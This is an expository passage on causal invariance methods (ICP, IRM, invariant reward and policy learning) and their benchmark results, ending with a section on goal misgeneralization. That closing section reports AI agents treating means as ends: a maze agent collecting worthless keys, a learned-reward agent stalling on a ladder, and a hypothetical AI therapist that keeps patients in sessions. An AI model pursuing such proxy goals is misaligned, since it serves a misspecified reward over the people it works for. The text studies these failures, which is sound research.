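In the middle row, the phone is equally accurate in both towns, so the equation that uses both clues is also invariant. Taking the intersection removes the phone. In the bottom row, walks vary equally in both towns, so the equation with no clues is also invariant and the intersection is empty. The distance still causes the walk, but the observer's data don't establish this. With data from only one setting, the intersection is always empty.

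If each of ICP's tests wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with a probability of at least 95% every predictor ICP returns is a direct cause. This is because the true set of direct causes is one of the subsets tested, and whenever it passes, the intersection of the passing subsets cannot contain anything outside it. The observer doesn't need to know what changed between the settings. With unlimited data, adding settings can only enlarge the set of causes that ICP can identify.

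Peters and colleagues applied the procedure to experiments in which biologists had disabled genes one at a time. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty subset failed. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so the subset containing only YPL273W passed. The answer therefore can't include any other gene, and it would be empty if a subset without YPL273W also passed.

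The guarantee covers false discoveries but not missed ones. If the observer records the distance in both metres and minutes, either measure may pass the test by itself, and the intersection of the passing sets then contains neither. The guarantee also requires that the settings not change the mechanism that produces the outcome. If the driver injures her knee before moving to the second town, even the correct equation can fail the test. The observer also can't create settings by splitting the data arbitrarily. Splitting by day of the week is safe, since her walk doesn't affect the calendar, but splitting by the phone's reading would sort the walks by their own length and distort the relation.

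Trying every subset soon becomes impractical, because 30 candidate predictors have more than a billion subsets. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even with two settings and linear relations. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time in every case.

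### Invariant risk minimisation

ICP also needs a list of meaningful variables, which a photograph doesn't provide. No single pixel is a cause of "cow", so there is no subset of pixels to look for. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a program that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so it learns to classify the background and fails on cows at the beach. But if 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the variation shows that grass is an unreliable clue.

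*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) therefore learns the variables as well. It divides the predictor into a *representation* φ, which turns the picture into a few numbers, and a classifier w, which turns those numbers into a prediction. Let Lₑ be the average error in setting e. The objective has two levels:

minimise Σₑ Lₑ(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to: in every setting e, no other classifier w̄ makes Lₑ(w̄∘φ) smaller.

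The first line favors accurate predictions. The second requires a single classifier to make the best possible use of φ in every setting. In the parking example, a representation that keeps only the phone's reading fails the second requirement, because the best weight is 0.67 in one town and 0.50 in the other. One that keeps only the distance meets it with a weight of 1. One that discards everything also meets it, since there is nothing left to weigh, but its larger error rules it out under the first line.

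IRM requires less than ICP in one respect, because only the average outcome, given the representation, has to stay the same across settings. Arjovsky and colleagues let the random part of the outcome vary more in some settings than in others, which would make ICP reject the true causes.

#### The gradient penalty

Solving the two-level problem exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every setting each time φ changes. Penalising the distance between w and each setting's best classifier would avoid this, but it makes φ hard to train. If φ shrinks the phone's reading to a thousandth of its size, the best classifier multiplies it by a thousand to compensate, so the penalty is large until φ drops the reading entirely, when it falls to zero. Training changes φ in small steps, so it cannot easily get past the large penalties to reach that point.

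Arjovsky and colleagues instead fix the classifier at w = 1, so that φ makes the prediction by itself, and minimise

Σₑ [ Lₑ(φ) + λ · (slope of Lₑ(w·φ) at w = 1)² ].

- Lₑ(φ) is the ordinary error in setting e.
- The slope measures how fast that error would change if we scaled all the predictions in setting e up or down slightly. If it is zero, no small change of scale would help.
- Squaring the slope makes both directions count as violations.
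- λ sets the price of a violation. At λ = 0 the method is ERM, and as λ grows the penalty approaches a strict requirement.

The pooled rule for the driver's walk, 0.71 D + 0.29 P, has a slope of −0.24 in the first town, where its predictions are too small, and +0.24 in the second, where they are too large. The squared slopes add up to a penalty of 0.12. The pooled rule's total error is 0.57 lower than that of using the distance alone, so it loses its advantage once λ is above about 4.8. In this example, only two linear rules have no penalty in either town, the correct one and the one that always predicts the average walk, so a large enough λ leads to the right answer.

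#### Coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built in 2019 from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to classify each digit as 0–4 or 5–9. The researchers changed a quarter of the labels at random, so a program that reads the digits perfectly is right 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training setting and 90% in the other, so it predicted the label better than the digit did. In the test setting, the colour matched the label only 10% of the time.

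| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test setting |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied on the colour and did far worse than guessing when the colours reversed. IRM, with only two training settings, came within about six points of a program that had no access to the colours.

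The comparison favored IRM, though. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's training options partly by its accuracy in the test setting, which nobody could do in a real application. When Kamath and colleagues drew the options at random, IRM still clearly beat ERM in the test setting. But the version of IRM that looked best on the training data did notably worse in the test setting than a program that makes no prediction at all.

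### More misleading features than settings

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows when IRM's objective has the right solution. In its model, each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two groups of hidden features. The *invariant* features have the same relation to the label in every setting. The *environmental* features also depend on the label, but in a way that varies between settings. The learner is given a mixture of the two groups, with unlimited data from each setting.

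If the mixture is linear, the solution to IRM's objective is the optimal invariant predictor exactly when there are more settings than environmental dimensions. To see why, suppose the animal pictures have two misleading features, the greenness of the ground and the cloudiness of the sky, with the same amount of random variation in every setting. The entries are the average differences between cow and camel pictures.

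| Country | Greenness | Cloudiness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Neither feature is stable on its own, but their sum is stable across the first two countries. IRM therefore treats the sum as invariant, and selects a predictor that includes it because the extra clue lowers the training error. The mistake only becomes visible in the third country, where the sum is not stable. In general, each setting adds one equation that a stable mixture must satisfy, and each misleading dimension adds one weight to adjust. A misleading mixture can normally satisfy all the equations as long as they don't outnumber the weights.

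Photographs can have thousands of misleading dimensions, while most datasets come from only a few settings. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that with too few settings, a predictor that uses only misleading features can pass IRM's test and beat the optimal invariant predictor in every training setting where those features are informative enough. Learning shared constraints is similarly limited by having too few tasks.

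Adding settings solves the problem only when the mixture is linear. For the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that does not use the misleading features near the typical examples of each training setting, but acts like ERM everywhere else. With 1,000 misleading dimensions, one such predictor differs from the optimal invariant one on fewer than one in a trillion training examples, so its penalty is practically zero and no realistic amount of data would reveal the difference. In a setting far enough from all the training settings, it acts like ERM on nearly every example. If the misleading features are strongly reversed there, it is wrong at least about 97.5% of the time.

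This proves that a bad predictor can score almost perfectly on IRM's objective, but it doesn't prove that training would find such a predictor. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction requires settings that barely overlap, so that the predictor can effectively memorise which region each one occupies. Even so, a near-zero penalty is no evidence about how a flexible predictor will behave far from its training data.

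### When more than one predictor passes

Kamath and colleagues found trouble in much smaller problems. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, each of which sometimes disagrees with the label. In their main example, the digit is wrong 10% of the time in every setting. The colour is wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training settings and 90% in the test setting. The table shows half the average squared error, with the penalty applied as a strict requirement.

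| Predictor | First training setting | Second training setting | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact two-level form | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, gradient form | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The exact form works as intended, but the practical one relies on the colour even more than ERM does, because the slope tests only whether scaling *all* the predictions would help. The chosen predictor is slightly too confident when digit and colour agree, and not confident enough when they disagree. Scaling the predictions up would increase the first error and reduce the second by the same amount, so the slope is zero in both settings even though both predictions are wrong in each. Kamath and colleagues show that the method makes the same choice however many settings are added, as long as the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in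 each. When they trained neural networks on the corresponding images, IRM did about as badly as ERM, rather than worse.

The exact form of IRM can also choose a bad predictor, because several predictors may be invariant. In another example, two clues each take the value −1, 0 or 1, and 0 carries no information. In every setting, the average outcome for a given value of either clue is 0.3 times that value. Either clue therefore gives an invariant predictor, but no invariant predictor uses both, so IRM has to choose. The first clue is 0 a third of the time everywhere, while the second might be 0 only 13% of the time in the training settings and 93% of the time elsewhere. IRM would then pick the second clue, which gives almost no help outside training. Its error is 0.461 in training and 0.497 elsewhere, compared with 0.470 everywhere for the first clue. These differences are small, but the example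 shows that when several predictors are invariant, the training settings determine which one IRM uses, just as they would for ERM.

Whether an invariance holds beyond the training settings depends on how the settings are related. Kamath and colleagues describe a continuous range of settings in which an observer could see the whole first quarter, which contains infinitely many settings, and still find relations that fail in later ones. If the probabilities vary *analytically*, meaning so smoothly that a small stretch of a curve determines the rest, almost any two settings are enough for the exact form when the inputs and outcomes take finitely many values. An observer therefore needs a reason to believe that new settings vary in the same way as the old ones, and the training data cannot provide that reason.

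No relation is exactly the same in two finite datasets, which causes a further difficulty. In one two-bit problem with three training settings, the strict gradient form finds the invariant predictor when given the exact error rates. When Kamath and colleagues changed those rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might, it returned the predictor that always outputs 0. A moderate λ avoids this, but they know of no principled way to choose λ.

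### Results on benchmarks

IRM was developed mainly for real images, but its results on them have been disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and IRM co-inventor Lopez-Paz, introduced DomainBed, a common test for methods that aim to predict well in new settings. The paper compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the best results on all of them.

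Results from 2025 and 2026 are similar. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) reports that none of the existing methods it tested consistently beat ERM on five DomainBed datasets. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) compares IRM and ERM using a small, frozen image network (ResNet-18), and *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares them using a larger one (ResNet-50). In these benchmarks, the settings are different kinds of image. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories. A program trains on three of these kinds and is tested on the fourth.

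| Benchmark | Network | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | ResNet-18 | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| VLCS | ResNet-18 | 74.3% | 74.5% |
| OfficeHome | ResNet-18 | 56.5% | 56.1% |
| PACS | ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 81.1% |
| OfficeHome | ResNet-50 | 66.6% | 58.2% |
| TerraInc | ResNet-50 | 47.2% | 38.7% |
| DomainNet | ResNet-50 | 41.6% | 30.6% |

IRM at best ties with ERM, and it does much worse with the larger network. On a smaller version of Colored MNIST, with 5,000 images per training setting, Behnam and Wang measured test-setting accuracy of 21.3% for IRM and 27.2% for ERM. Both figures varied by more than ten points between runs, so the gap between them means little, but both were well below the 50% expected from guessing.

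Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated one reason ERM does so well. People label most image datasets by looking at the images. If they do so the same way in every dataset, the relation between image and label is already invariant, and pooling the data does no harm.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) defend invariance by questioning the benchmarks used to test it. On most benchmarks, programs that are more accurate in the training settings are also more accurate in the new one. If misleading clues reversed in the new setting, as the colours do in Colored MNIST, programs that relied on them would gain accuracy in training and lose it in the test. The pattern therefore suggests that most benchmarks don't contain the harmful changes that invariance is supposed to protect against. They recommend the few datasets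 that do, and suggest building others around natural disruptions such as a pandemic.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that existing benchmarks already contain the harm but averages hide it. They searched the test sets for groups of similar examples on which programs with higher training accuracy do worse. In some benchmarks, these groups covered more than half of the test set. Their size is more persuasive than their existence, because a search for examples that break the usual pattern will always find a few.

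Both replies explain why ERM's success on benchmarks does not show that misleading clues are harmless. Neither is a defense of IRM, because the failures that Rosenfeld and Kamath and their colleagues proved occur precisely when misleading clues do change.

Behnam and Wang defend invariance differently, arguing that IRM often enforces the wrong kind. If the features cause the outcome, the outcome's distribution given the features should stay the same, which is the kind of invariance ICP and IRM use. If the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, the features' distribution given the outcome should stay the same. Under a third causal pattern, the features' overall distribution should stay the same. Their method, SaCRL, measures how badly the data violate each kind of invariance and puts the most weight on the one that fits best. It beat ERM by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.4 on VLCS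 and 3.1 on OfficeHome, and reached 45.2% on their version of Colored MNIST.

These gains are real but should be discounted somewhat. Behnam and Wang used accuracy in the test setting to choose the strength of the penalty, as Arjovsky and colleagues had done. When they trained the whole network instead of freezing it, SaCRL, IRM and ERM all scored about 95% on PACS photographs. Their explanation of why IRM fails is also doubtful. On Colored MNIST, a rival method that always enforces the kind of invariance they consider correct scored 10.3%, the lowest of all and about what a program would get by looking only at the colour. They attribute this to a penalty too weak to overcome the colour. On PACS, their own test rejected all three kinds of invariance for every choice of training images, so SaCRL was selecting the nearest approximation to a relation that did not strictly hold.

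## Applying causal invariance to rewards and policies

In Colored MNIST, colour was a misleading clue because its relation to the label changed between settings. Demonstrations can contain similar clues. Suppose several drivers show an observer the way from the port to the hospital, and the driver who supplies most of the routes likes the coast road. An observer who pools the routes may conclude that driving along the coast is part of the task. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) try to remove such clues by treating each demonstrator as a separate setting.

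### One task, many demonstrators

Invariance methods need an outcome to predict, so Ovinnikov and colleagues give every move an *optimality label*, which is 1 if the move is as good as an expert's. The probability of a 1 is proportional to e^r, where r is the reward for the move, so inferring the reward means finding the features of a move that predict its label. They assume that all the demonstrators do the same task well and differ only in their personal preferences. Features that matter for the task should then predict the label equally well for every demonstrator, unlike features that only one of them likes.

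To enforce this, they add the gradient penalty from invariant risk minimisation to maximum-entropy IRL, where it takes a simple form. For demonstrator e, the penalty is

‖average features of e's routes − average features of the routes the learned reward produces‖².

Suppose two drivers always reach the hospital, but one takes the coast road on 80% of trips and the other on 20%. If a driver following the learned reward takes the coast road half the time, the coast-road feature adds 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 to the total penalty, the lowest amount any frequency can give. Reaching the hospital adds nothing, provided that driver also gets there every time. The learner can reduce the penalty further only by shrinking the coast-road feature, which also shrinks its contribution to the reward.

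Ovinnikov and colleagues first tried this in a small grid where three groups of demonstrators took different paths to the same corner. One group supplied most of the routes and another supplied at most three. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL overfitted to the demonstrated routes, while the penalised version learned a reward that took the different paths into account. In a second grid, five groups each supplied 50 routes from left to right, and only the penalised version learned a reward that favoured moving right in general. They judged both results by comparing maps of the learned rewards.

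The experiments on simulated robots used adversarial IRL, in which a program learns to distinguish the demonstrators' moves from those of a policy in training, and its output serves as the reward. The researchers applied the invariance penalty to this program, then changed the robots' body mass and trained new policies from scratch on the learned rewards. The table gives the average true reward these policies earned. The smoothness penalty is a standard way to prevent overfitting and is unrelated to causality.

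| Robot | Demonstrator | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | 3,565 | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

With two other adversarial methods, the invariance penalty had the highest average for all five robots, though it often remained far below the demonstrator. These gains are useful, but they are little evidence that the penalty discards personal preferences, because the demonstrators had none. Ovinnikov and colleagues made the demonstrations diverse by adding random noise to 30% of a single expert policy's actions. For the hopper and the half-cheetah, the smoothness penalty did about as well as the invariance penalty. The researchers chose the strength of the invariance penalty separately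 for each robot and name this dependence on tuning as the method's main limitation.

### What varies decides what remains

The method keeps what the demonstrators have in common. They share a task, so it keeps the task goal and discards what is particular to each person. An observer who wants to know one person's values needs to watch that person do many different tasks instead. The table shows the parking spaces that three drivers chose on three errands.

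| Driver | Catching a train | Collecting a sofa | Staying overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | by the entrance, blocking nobody | wide, blocking nobody | cheap, blocking nobody |
| Bea | by the entrance, in the shade | wide, in the shade | cheap, in the shade |
| Carl | by the entrance, under a lamp | wide, under a lamp | cheap, under a lamp |

Ovinnikov and colleagues' design corresponds to a column, where different drivers run the same errand. All three drivers park by the entrance when they have a train to catch, and an invariance method would treat Ana's concern for her neighbours as noise. In Ana's row, the entrance, the width and the price matter only on some errands, but she never blocks anyone. An observer who sees only Ana's train trip, Bea's sofa trip and Carl's overnight stay will find nothing in common, even though every driver has a lasting preference and every errand has a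 goal.

Ovinnikov and colleagues mention that settings could also differ in their dynamics or starting states. If only the dynamics vary, the person and the task stay fixed, so the invariant part is the total reward, as in the example of the two towns.

None of these designs can show whether a feature that appears in every cell belongs to the person or the task. If all three drivers use only legal bays on every errand, comparing drivers within a column suggests that this is part of the task, while comparing errands within a row suggests that it is part of the person. The observer would need to see a driver who ignores the rule, or an errand on which Ana ignores it.

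### Is a new task just a new setting?

Switching designs doesn't require a new algorithm. The observer sorts one driver's record by errand instead of sorting one errand's record by driver. But invariance methods work only if the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same across settings. A new errand changes what makes a parking space good, so it changes the mechanism that produces the driver's choices.

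Suppose Ana's θ for boxing in a neighbour is −3 on every errand, and she chooses noisily between a space that boxes someone in and one that doesn't. With λ = 1, her choices are:

| Errand | Advantage of the blocking space in R | Advantage including θ | How often she takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| Second | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 73% |

Her concern for her neighbours never changes, but the relation between whether a space blocks someone and whether she chooses it does. If an invariance method's only input is whether a space blocks someone, and it treats each errand as a setting, it would reject that input as unstable, even though it reflects the only lasting value in the table.

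The same approach worked for Ana in the earlier table because she blocked nobody on any errand, and the errand decided only which harmless space she took. The grid worlds relied on the same condition with the roles reversed, since every demonstrator reached the goal and preferences decided only the path. Treating tasks as settings is therefore most reasonable for a constraint that holds on every errand. It fails for a value that the driver trades off against the errand.

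### Giving the observer the task goal

The analogy can still hold when there is a trade-off if the observer also knows R. With R included, the odds of taking the blocking space are e^(θ + R) to 1 on every errand, and only the value of R changes between errands. Taking the logarithm of the odds in each row gives −3, −1 and 1, and subtracting R gives θ = −3 every time. This is also a useful check, because a different answer on one errand would mean that θ had changed there, that the observer had the wrong R, or that the model of her choices was wrong.

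The repair fails if the observer knows only the errand's name. A flexible program can then learn one rule for "train" and another for "sofa", which together fit every errand without capturing any lasting value. The input must describe the goal in terms that different errands share, such as how much each one rewards a short walk.

Even with a good description, the observer needs to see enough combinations. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) study this problem in *reward models*, programs that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. They used a well-known set of chatbot conversations. In one half, people made ordinary requests and judged how helpful the answers were. In the other half, people tried to provoke harmful answers and judged how harmless the answers were. An extended version adds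 artificial judgements of harmlessness to the first half and of helpfulness to the second.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave their reward models the goal used for each judgement and varied how often it matched the type of request. When the two always matched in training, all three model designs scored just under 55% on mismatched examples, where guessing gives 50%. Including the goal didn't help because each goal had appeared only with its usual type of request. Similarly, an observer who has seen Ana in a hurry only at the station can't tell what she would do in a hurry outside a friend's house. Accuracy rose as mismatched examples became more common in training. The design that discouraged the model from encoding the type of request did best, especially when mismatches were rare.

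Features of the options can also overlap too little, as when two qualities are strongly correlated in the training data. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and tested reward models on answers where the two qualities pulled in opposite directions. Accuracy was 64.5% when the qualities were uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. The correlation in the original data was 0.63.

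Goals also don't always add to values in the simple way that θ + R suggests. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which has a different ideal level in a summary than in a story, so no fixed bonus for short answers fits both. A model can include a separate ideal for each kind of task, but it has to learn each one from data that includes that combination of task and value. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also leave open what to do when nobody records the person's goal, beyond asking people for their reasons or guessing from other information about them.

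### Policies that ignore unreliable clues

An agent acting in a new setting may not need to know anyone's reward function, only which clues to act on. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that sees clues, picks an action and receives a reward. The clues and any hidden variables may change between settings, but the rule that turns them and the agent's action into a reward stays the same.

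In a simplified version of their example, a hidden state is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first action gives a reward equal to the hidden state, and the second gives a reward equal to its negative. In training, a visible clue always equals the hidden state, so an agent that follows the clue gets a reward of 1 per round. In a new setting, the clue always has the opposite sign, so the same agent gets −1 per round. An agent that ignores the clue averages 0 in both settings.

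Saengkyongam and colleagues look for sets of clues that predict the reward in the same way in every setting, then find the best policy that uses only such a set. Testing a set is harder than in ordinary prediction because the old data may come from an agent that followed an unreliable clue, so that clue affects the rewards through the agent's actions. To correct for this, they resample the data to imitate an agent that uses only the clues under test.

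If the invariance extends to new settings, the resulting policy provably does at least as well in each of them as always taking the same action. It also has the best worst-case performance of any policy if, among other conditions, the possible settings include ones where the unreliable clues carry no information.

This matters only when something relevant is hidden. If the agent in the example could see the hidden state, it would not need the clue, and the best action in each state would be the same in every setting. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove more generally that when the observed clues account for every effect of the setting on the reward, ordinary learning from pooled data already finds the best policy.

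A medical example illustrates both cases. The right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, depends partly on a patient's genes. Saengkyongam and colleagues used records of 5,700 patients and divided the research groups that supplied them into four clusters, which roughly matched continents. When the genetic data were included, the invariant policy did about as well in an unseen cluster as policies that ignored the clusters. They then hid the two genetic factors and added an artificial clue whose relation to the genes varied between clusters. This time the invariant policy did better in most of the unseen clusters, though in one it still used the artificial clue.

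These results leave invariance a narrow role in finding a driver's values. If the observer sees her task goals and everything else that matters, pooling the data from her errands is enough, provided the errands overlap. If her task goals are hidden and differ between errands, treating them as hidden variables can keep the rule for rewards fixed, but the errand then affects her reward through something the observer can't see. No set of observed variables will predict her reward in the same way on every errand, so the method returns nothing.

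Invariance helps in the cases between these, such as when the observer knows the goal of every errand but not where the traffic wardens are. If yellow paint indicates wardens on shopping trips but not on evening visits, the driver's dislike of it is an unstable clue that the method can remove.

### When only differences between actions stay the same

A weaker requirement looks better suited to choices. In *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues, 2023), a setting may change the outcome directly, as long as it changes the outcome of every action by the same amount. If x stands for the clues, t for the action and e for the setting, the expected outcome must have the form

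ψ(x, t) + ν(x, e).

The second term can be anything, because it doesn't depend on the action and so never affects which action is best.

However, a task goal normally changes the differences between actions. In the original parking example, R was higher for the tight space by 1 on the first street and by 2 on the second. A task goal that met the new requirement on every errand would add the same amount to every space, so it would never influence a choice. An experimenter could avoid this problem by treating a batch of errands as one setting and balancing the task goals within each batch, as the hierarchical models required. The average difference in total reward would then be θ in every batch.

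The weaker requirement is useful when the settings are people. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues applied it to a trial of a phone app that sometimes prompted users to walk, treating each of 27 users as a separate setting. The outcome was the number of steps in the next half hour. Some people walk more than others with or without a prompt, and no set of clues predicted the number of steps in the same way for everyone. But five sets, including the time of day alone, predicted the *effect* of a prompt consistently. Every set that included how often people used the app failed. As in Ovinnikov and colleagues' design, the people vary, so the result is a rule about when prompts help people in general, and it leaves out whatever makes one user respond differently from the rest.

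### Invariance in training language models

Researchers have also begun to use invariance to train language models. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) want a model to respond to what a person is asking for, however the person words it. Each setting presents the same request in a different form. A program can check the answers to some forms, such as multiple-choice questions. Another language model has to grade the answers to open-ended forms, which it does less reliably.

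V-REx, a common invariance penalty, penalises the variance of the error across settings. A model that gets 10% of multiple-choice questions and 50% of open-ended ones wrong can remove this variance by improving on the open-ended questions or by getting worse at the multiple-choice ones. Wang and colleagues prevent the second outcome by using the checkable forms as an *anchor*. Their penalty pulls the open-ended results towards the anchor but does not pull on the anchor itself. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter model got every form of a problem right, first on forms like those in training and then on new ones.

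| Problems | No penalty | V-REx | Anchored penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 71%, 14% | 35%, 9% | 85%, 61% |
| Moral choices | 34%, 15% | 7%, 4% | 60%, 48% |
| Mathematics | 65%, 41% | 61%, 42% | 64%, 61% |

V-REx did the most harm on safety and moral choices, where grading is least reliable. Most of the mathematics problems have checkable answers in every form, so V-REx could do little harm there.

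The anchored penalty works well here, but the improvement depends on the researchers knowing which setting to trust. The penalty also lowers open-ended scores that exceed the anchor, on the assumption that they come from a fooled grader rather than a better answer. The experiment varies only the wording, so it doesn't show whether the model would act on the same values in a different task.

Other methods build invariance into the reward model, often by specifying the irrelevant feature in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) creates pairs of answers that differ only in features that should not matter, and trains the reward model to score each pair as a tie. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates relevant from irrelevant features inside the model. On mathematical problems, its rewards barely changed with answer length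 (a standard deviation of 0.03 across lengths). Ignoring length makes sense in mathematics, but the length of a summary is part of what the person asked for, so a reward model that ignored it would discard part of the task goal.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that the relevant hidden features are identifiable even without a measured stand-in for the irrelevant ones, if the text is generated as their model assumes. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) clusters the training data to form settings instead of using labelled ones. Because nobody chooses whether the clusters separate people, tasks or something else, it is hard to say what the invariant part represents.

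*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps the variation between people. A reward model trained on a fixed set of types of people predicts poorly for someone of a new type, so the aim is a model that adapts to a new person using a few of their choices. For an observer who wants to know one driver's values, this is more useful than a reward that everyone shares. But if the driver's few choices all come from one errand, they still reflect both her values and the errand's goal.

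## When constant behaviour is not a lasting value

Every method so far looks for something that stays the same while the tasks change. Suppose the driver has run a hundred errands without boxing anyone in. She may still not care about her neighbours. She may want to avoid quarrels, she may be acting from habit, her car may be too wide for the tight spaces, or there may have been a traffic warden on every street. More errands of the same kind would not rule out any of these explanations. Distinguishing each one from a value requires a different kind of variation.

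### Means that help in every task

If the driver leaves room only to avoid quarrels, she is pursuing an instrumental goal. The observer can test this by finding an errand where blocking someone does harm but can't lead to a quarrel. For example, if she parks a hire car in a town she will never visit again, anyone she blocks will be just as stuck but won't come to her door to complain. If she cares about the people she might block, she will still leave room. Similar tests are hard to find for money or a full tank, because they help with almost every errand.

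Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this kind on a program that had learned a maze game by trial and error. The program earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The researchers then gave it mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The program usually collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless and fetching them delayed its points.

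#### When the observer confuses means with ends

An observer can make the same mistake about someone else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

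The paper's main example shows how much harm a slight confusion can do. It has three states:

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | stay, or try to reach the means, which works with probability ε |
| Means | −1 | stay, or go on to the end |
| End | M | return to the common state |

Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the common state and 1% in each of the others, and averages 0.97 per step. An agent that stops at the means gets −1 per step, the worst result possible.

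The means has a low reward but a high *value*, which here is the total reward the agent can expect from that state on, over and above its long-run average. With these numbers, the value of the means is about 97 higher than that of the common state, because the end comes next. Now suppose the observer mixes a little value V into the true reward r:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV.

With β = 0.03, the means appears to be worth 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 = 1.94 per step more than the common state, while always moving on appears to be worth only about 1.00. An agent that maximises r̂ therefore stays at the means forever.

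In general, stopping appears to earn about βM − 1 per step. Moving on earns about εM, because the agent reaches the end on only a fraction ε of its steps. Stopping earns more when β exceeds roughly ε + 1/M. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of confusion, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to the worst result.

They name two conditions that make an environment this sensitive:

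- The agent can't often return to the states with high rewards.
- It can often visit other states that have a high value but give a reward well below average.

Their theorem covers only the three-state example, though they expect the problem to be much more common. Reward shaping avoids this problem because its bonuses cancel along any path. Here, the agent collects the bonus again at every step it stays.

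The confusion arises easily when researchers learn rewards from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. People tend to prefer the clip that ends in a promising position, but a common learning method assumes that they count only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the method learns V instead of r when each clip lasts one step and both start from the same state. They point to an earlier experiment with the arcade game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player must cross a ladder to get a key, but an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

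They also imagine an AI therapist for compulsive handwashing that learns to value each minute a patient goes without washing. A cure would end the sessions, but the patient can repeat short abstentions indefinitely, so the therapist never builds up to longer ones.

#### A key without a door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in small mazes drawn as text. They varied whether a key was useful.

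| Maze | Picked up the key | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short routes, useless key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| The same two routes, no key | – | 75.5% |

The top row alone would fit an agent that values keys for their own sake. But when the door was removed, the agent left the key alone in 83% of runs, which shows that most of the attraction was instrumental. Some attraction remained, because the agent favoured the route with the key over an equal route without it, while an agent with no interest in the key would choose each about half the time. In the maze without a door, 75% of the agent's mistaken moves were towards the key. That figure is harder to interpret, because only about 3% of moves were mistakes and Arghal and colleagues don't report how many of them would be towards the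 key by chance.

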